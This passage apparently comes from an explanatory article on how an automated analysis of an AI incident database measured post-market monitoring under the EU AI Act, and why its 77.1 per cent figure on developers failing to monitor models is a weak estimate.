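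The other percentages should be read with similar caution. Newspapers are more likely to mention that a company withdrew a product than that the company had been monitoring it, and incidents that companies catch and fix quietly may never reach the database. Nobody checked the program's coding against experts' judgements. The AI Act became law only in 2024, so it did not yet apply when many of the incidents happened.

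The provisions that the program looked for also cover systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software for hiring or medical decisions. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). The 77.1 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often the developers of ChatGPT or Claude fail to monitor their models. Regulators could produce a better estimate from the confidential reports they now receive if they recorded when each incident began, who noticed it, and how long the developer took to contain it.
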